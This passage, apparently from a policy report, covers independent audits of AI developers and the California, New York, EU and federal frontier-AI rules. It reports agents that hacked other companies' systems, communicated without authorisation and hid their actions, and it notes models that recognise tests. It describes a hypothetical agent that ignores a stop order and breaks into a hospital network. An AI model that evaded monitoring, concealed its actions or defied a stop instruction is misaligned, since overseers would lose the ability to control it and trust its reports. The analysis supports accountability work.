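Most outside work on frontier AI has been much narrower. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators have typically received a version of a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. They give the model tasks, score its answers and report what it can do. Such tests can be very useful. The UK institute, for example, needed only six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. But testing the finished model can't show how quickly staff respond to alarms or what the model did during training.

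Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release and narrowed its work to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

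More time would improve these tests but would not let evaluators see inside the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An on-site evaluator can ask an engineer why a number looks odd, and follow up an unexpected finding without negotiating a new contract.

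Embedded evaluators would pose some risk to companies because they will sometimes see things unrelated to the assessment. Developers can reduce this risk by supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would start by assessing how the company monitors and restricts its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and whether its models behave as intended.

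Amodei has committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement of this kind, and Altman then did the same for OpenAI. In mid-September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have employee-like access.

### What outsiders have found inside

Outsiders have already made several shorter visits. The table below draws on Charnock and colleagues' account, the list of publications in METR's *Updates*, and news reports of the Anthropic assessment.

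| Company and date | Who went in | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | Several vulnerabilities nobody had known about |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | A 91-page report |
| Anthropic, August–October 2026 | METR, 11 weeks | How fast AI is speeding up the company's research | Progress about twice as fast as before; much of the evidence redacted |
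| OpenAI, published October 2026 | One METR and one Redwood employee, three weeks | The system that monitors internal AI agents | A number of new vulnerabilities |

The two tests of monitoring systems are good evidence that outside testing is useful. In only three weeks, one or two people found weaknesses in systems that developers had built to catch their own models misbehaving.

#### The summer's agent incidents

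In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into several companies' systems, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The breach of Hugging Face was the most serious case, and OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing it. Anthropic and Meta also had incidents, but METR and Redwood's published investigation concerned OpenAI.

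The outsiders' 91-page report is narrower in scope than the 37-page account OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That choice was reasonable, since much of what led to the breach happened in that week. But readers have to rely on OpenAI for what happened before that week and how the company responded afterwards.

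The investigators, METR and Redwood, couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Without the model, they could describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why. The team was also too small for the amount of material, so it handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In late July, about a month before the report came out, METR had said a thorough investigation would require running the models to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

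Even so, they gave people outside the company an independent account of the scale of the attack and the agents' conduct. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. In Bovens's terms, the findings had reached a forum that could question the company, though that forum had not ordered the investigation or set its scope.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

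METR investigated a different danger at Anthropic. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards for them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions on 5 November.

It had extraordinary access. Staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, code output and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers met them often. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and excluded some topics from the interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes these terms at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

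METR's main measure was an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic maintains. Since October 2025 the index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

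Finding the cause was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It estimated that AI itself contributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make a company equally faster. METR also warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress.

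METR, an outside group with access to unreleased models, could correct the public record here. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey.

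Readers can't check the strongest part of METR's case. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

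His second reason is a good one. If the danger is that AI research speeds up, publishing a guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. But this gives Anthropic no reason to keep the full report from a second independent reviewer or a government body that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the information.

Two weeks before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic also allowed METR to publish its finding that Anthropic's latest risk report understated the problem. That is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its right of redaction to suppress criticism, though nobody outside the two organisations can rule it out. Charnock and colleagues propose a contract under which the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, the evaluator would keep editorial control, and the report would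 state whether a redaction affected its conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR met only the last of these conditions.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of her colleagues' report, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The report might have practical consequences, because Anthropic's policy makes outside review of its risk reports compulsory depending partly on whether a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decides this itself, so an outside opinion could press the company to agree but could not force it to.

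### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn a great deal from employees, who can tell them which records matter and what is missing from those records. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what happens to employees who talk to auditors.

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are doing. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

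Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for her work, and that the IT department had failed to remove that access.

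OpenAI says all three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company's research leaders said in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that their investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. They gave no specifics, saying employment matters are private. METR declined to comment.

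Nobody outside OpenAI can say who is right, though both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a genuine complaint about how someone handled documents and still frighten the colleagues who remain, especially if it won't say what the person did.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull away from METR, but OpenAI did not cut METR off. On 22 October METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring system, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The October project may have been under way before the dismissals, but the November agreements came afterwards. No published evidence shows whether OpenAI's employees now speak less freely to METR.

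Whistleblower laws can help an employee who reports a danger, but auditing depends on much more ordinary conversations between staff and assessors. An agreement could state in advance what staff may show an assessor, and require the company to put any alleged breach in writing and to tell the assessor when it removes the person they deal with. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on information handling and legal protections before an assessment starts. If OpenAI had published such rules, outsiders could at least have known what line the three allegedly crossed.

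### Who picks the auditor and who pays

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, including about $71 million in commitments that it raised in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on developers, because it needs access to their unreleased models and gets free use of their products. METR acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture's position is more awkward because it also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release about the evaluation partnership.

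The best evidence on how such arrangements affect auditors comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

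The two-year experiment covered 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams repeated the measurements at a random selection of sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

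Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) exceeded the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number let the client pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

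The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment, the repeat checks and the bonuses together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Some of this would carry over fairly directly to AI. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as the factories did under the old system. The developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public agency or the Standards Authority that three of them are planning could assign the auditors. A second team could repeat a random part of each audit. A claim such as the 30-minute rule could be checked much like a pollution reading, because two teams with the same logs should get the same response times.

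Other features would be harder to copy. The factories had to meet a numerical limit. Nobody has set one for how likely a model is to deceive its users, so there would be no basis for paying auditors an accuracy bonus. Gujarat also had enough audit firms for a random draw to be meaningful. AI has only a handful, and they specialise, so a random draw could pick an unsuitable one, such as a biology laboratory to examine agent monitoring. Random rotation would also leave auditors less familiar with a company's systems, and Charnock and colleagues think that familiarity would speed up the investigation of incidents.

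The largest difference is that factories in Gujarat had to be audited, and a regulator received the results and could punish the factories. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove their need to please a paying client, but evaluators would still need to stay welcome at the companies they evaluate, which is the dependence METR describes.

### What auditors still lack

#### Better tests

Several evaluators acknowledge that their results prove little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result applies much beyond the situation tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and is one of Charnock's co-authors, said that the difficulty grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents. Mallen still thinks the work has produced knowledge, including fairly strong evidence that when current AIs cheat at a task, they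 aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

Auditing is harder when models can recognise tests, since a model that behaves well only under observation will pass. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of models' conduct and 36 tests of their abilities. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of test, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

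Embedded assessors can partly get round this problem by studying what models did in real work, where the setting isn't fake. But agents that try to hide their tracks, as OpenAI's did, could tamper with the records of that work. METR therefore argues that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most critical security systems. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on methods for the two highest assurance levels, and want leading developers to try those methods early.

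#### More auditors

One or two METR and Redwood employees ran each test of a monitoring system, and a small team spent six days on the breach that most alarmed the public. Organisations of this size couldn't supply permanent assessors to every major developer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, and partnerships between groups with different skills.

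Expanding outside auditing also carries risks. An auditor that holds confidential information from several developers is an attractive target, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Expanding too quickly could also fill the field with firms that can run a compliance checklist but don't know how to attack a monitoring system.

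#### A right to enter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois' SB 315 includes a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues also propose incentives that don't need a general mandate, such as making audits a condition of government contracts.

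Better terms for evaluators would help in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators either what they ask for or a specific reason for refusing. Serious findings would go to the board and, if the company failed to act, to a government body. Under these terms there would be a written record of any refusal, which outsiders lack in the dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research.

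#### A standard to audit against

AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, such as its length and any conflicts of interest, but doesn't define what makes a company safe. Until someone defines this, auditors can check facts more easily than they can judge safety. For example, an auditor could report that OpenAI's staff paused every suspicious activity within 30 minutes, but would have no agreed basis for deciding whether that is fast enough.

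Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a nonprofit that writes standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would probably act faster than a government agency, and it would limit developers' ability to shop for the most lenient auditor. The accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors before any such body exists, so the standard will have to be set in each company's contract.

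## What do AI safety laws add to companies' own rules?

The first laws on frontier AI mostly make companies write their own safety standards instead of setting the standard that auditors lack. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to a public authority. California and the EU also protect employees who raise concerns. Relying on companies' own frameworks let legislators act before anyone agreed on how to measure the danger, but it makes the public's protection depend on what each company chose to promise.

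### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model helped to make a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaped control.

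The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set any threshold or specify how good a safeguard must be. An earlier bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, included outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and Wiener left the audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

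With each new model, companies must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

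A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need permission, and, as Zhu pointed out, the justification can be general. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that described a weakened safeguard as a clarification might violate that rule.

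Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and far less for the leading developers.

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's own rules, which the company can usually interpret with some authority because it wrote them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with High ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

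California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both claims rest on older and more general law than SB 53. They allow the state to seek changes in how OpenAI works and any profits from the practices it challenges, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports, whereas SB 53 offers only the capped penalty.

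### Which incidents companies must report

Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
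- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control, but there were no reports of injuries. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, which might fit the last category, but only if the company decided that their deception had materially increased a catastrophic risk. So SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the breach, though the company announced it anyway.

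Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), which asked state agencies for recommendations on widening the definition to cover such incidents. The resulting report also proposed cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The public can't read the incident reports, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law because they might contain information that threatens public safety. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The law covers so few companies that the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

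### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

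An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report, a burden heavy enough to make a careless dismissal expensive.

Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The list of people to whom employees may report does not include outside evaluators or journalists, so these rules would not protect those conversations. They might protect the warnings he says he gave inside the company, if those concerned a danger that the law covers. California's advisers want to extend protection to contractors and former employees. Letting staff speak to the auditor would help audits more.

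### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days.

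New York's RAISE Act gives companies less time to report incidents, with a deadline of 72 hours. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad power to enforce the law and write rules, so the department can add detail without a new statute. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

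### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risk comes from the Act, so a company can't avoid it by writing a weak framework.

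The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, signatories keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art and reassess them every year or sooner. They send each new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. They also give the office a report justifying each model's release. The public gets only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories also commit not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Since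 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act.

Signatories must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, and request that a provider reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's cap for a single violation.

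| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | Framework, and a report with each model | Framework and disclosures about models | Summaries, where necessary |
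| Changed framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Send to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
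| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

### A loosened threshold and a serious incident

Suppose a large developer sells a model in all three places, and the laws stay as they were in December 2026. Its framework requires extra monitoring for any model that "can" break into a well-defended network without human help. On 1 March 2027 the company changes "can" to "can reliably". Its newest model succeeds in three tests out of ten, so the framework no longer requires the monitoring. On 10 June an agent running on that model ignores an instruction to stop and breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital cancels a day's operations, but no patient comes to harm.

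The developer must send the new framework and its changelog to the AI Office by 8 March. California and New York require it to publish the framework and a justification by 31 March. It could truthfully explain that test results vary and that it wanted a more precise criterion. The AI Office could ask why the remaining risk was acceptable, but neither state's law gives anyone that responsibility.

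After the break-in, the Code gives the developer until 15 June to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. California requires no report, because the loss of control injured nobody and the harm is far below the catastrophic level. If a patient had been injured because of the cancelled operations, the developer would have had to report it to California by 25 June. New York would have required a report within 72 hours if the incident met its definition.

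The developer also followed its amended framework. The missing monitoring would have been a violation in California under the old wording, but under the new wording the attorney general would have to show that the justification was misleading. The Commission would have an easier case, because it could argue that the company had failed in its separate duty to reduce the risk.

In March, anybody who compared the two versions could have found the added word. The public would not learn about the break-in itself through the laws. Even if the injury had made the break-in reportable in California, it would appear only in the state's next yearly summary, without the company's name. People would learn the rest only if the hospital, the company or a journalist chose to tell them.

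### Do the laws set a minimum level of safety?

California and New York set a minimum for disclosure and otherwise hold companies to their own commitments. A covered developer must now have a safety framework, which several companies lacked even after promising one at Seoul, and can't lie about following it. But the penalties also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53's effect.

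The EU comes closer to setting a minimum standard because its AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk. But companies that sign the Code propose their own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Although the Commission can reject a company's reasoning, it has not set a figure for acceptable risk like the ones the HSE gave British nuclear operators.

A few US states are moving in the same direction. Illinois has gone further than California with a signed law that requires annual independent audits, Fortune (2026) reports. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set independence rules for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. All such auditors must register starting in 2029.

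A November report by Newsom's advisers proposes changes to SB 53's design. Its main proposals include state-written baseline standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, though the developer could challenge the order in court (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

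None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that Newsom had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before leaving office.

### China's rules

China already has standards that companies didn't write for themselves. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess its security and file it with the authorities. In practice, a company can't launch the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing. Under the national standard that officials use, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable.

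However, the first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The other categories mostly concern discrimination, business misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. A model could pass and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a breakout during internal testing like OpenAI's. China's system shows that a government can make developers wait for approval, but it mostly tests for a different danger from the one that worries California's legislators.

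### The federal bills

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Two House proposals drew on the state laws but would also have overridden them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, closely follows the frontier rules in California, New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it would freeze state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written.

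The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, goes well beyond SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's main provisions. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer decide everything that goes in their own. Large developers would have to undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted version. Any loss of control would be a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

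The bill would also cover companies that fall outside SB 53's "large" category. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large under the bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI development in that time. This matters because a well-funded company can train a dangerous model before it sells much.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set an actual safety standard for the largest developers. A licensed outside organisation would have to assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. This standard is demanding for a model of little use, but it sets no upper limit on risk. A developer that persuaded the assessor its model would cure several major diseases could justify a risk that Britain's HSE would call unacceptable whatever the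 benefits.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days unless renewed, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds any other way. This procedure would also protect companies, since Anthropic had no such published procedure when the government imposed export controls on its models in June.

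#### Overriding state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. These are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

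Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will have to be reintroduced.

If a federal law let stricter state laws survive, a court may struggle to say which law is stricter. For example, New York could require companies to report a narrow set of incidents within 72 hours, while a federal rule gave them more time to report a broader set. Congress could avoid the problem by comparing laws one duty at a time and letting companies follow the shorter deadline and the broader definition.

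The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

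Pressure can still defeat a bill when the legal argument against it is weak. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate it considered a bill much like SB 53 "unfixable", and that the bill died there after a House committee had passed it without dissent.

### The case against stricter rules

Industry groups argue that different rules in each state cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist attributes to faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general (legislatures passed 131 in 2025), so it is weak evidence of what a frontier safety law that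 applies to a handful of companies would cost.

The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example at a debate in December, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. The frontier safety laws don't yet have a conflict like that. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a developer can satisfy both with much the same documents. Complying could cost more if California adopts its own technical standards and licensed testers while other states choose different ones. The best argument for a single federal law therefore concerns future state rules more than current ones.

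Another objection is that rules written for today's models go out of date. The R Street Institute recalls that when Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, he said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53's definition of an incident became outdated within seven months, which supports the objection. Its computing threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, because some dangerous models would then fall below it.

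But companies' own frameworks have become outdated just as quickly, and legislators can plan for change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its main definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them. New York's regulator can write new rules itself. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That protects companies behind the frontier from added burdens, but it doesn't address capable models trained with less computing. Fast change is also a reason not to freeze state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's bill, at the same debate.

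Strict rules could also entrench the largest companies. If audits, reports and legal advice cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Laws can soften this effect by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does, and by adding duties as companies grow. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment.

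Exemptions don't help a company that has just outgrown them, and it may have to wait for one of the few qualified auditors while its larger rivals already have theirs. California's advisers have suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies to keep the auditors independent. This would also let the state make sure that a newly covered company gets one.

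## Can courts and insurers hold developers to a public standard?

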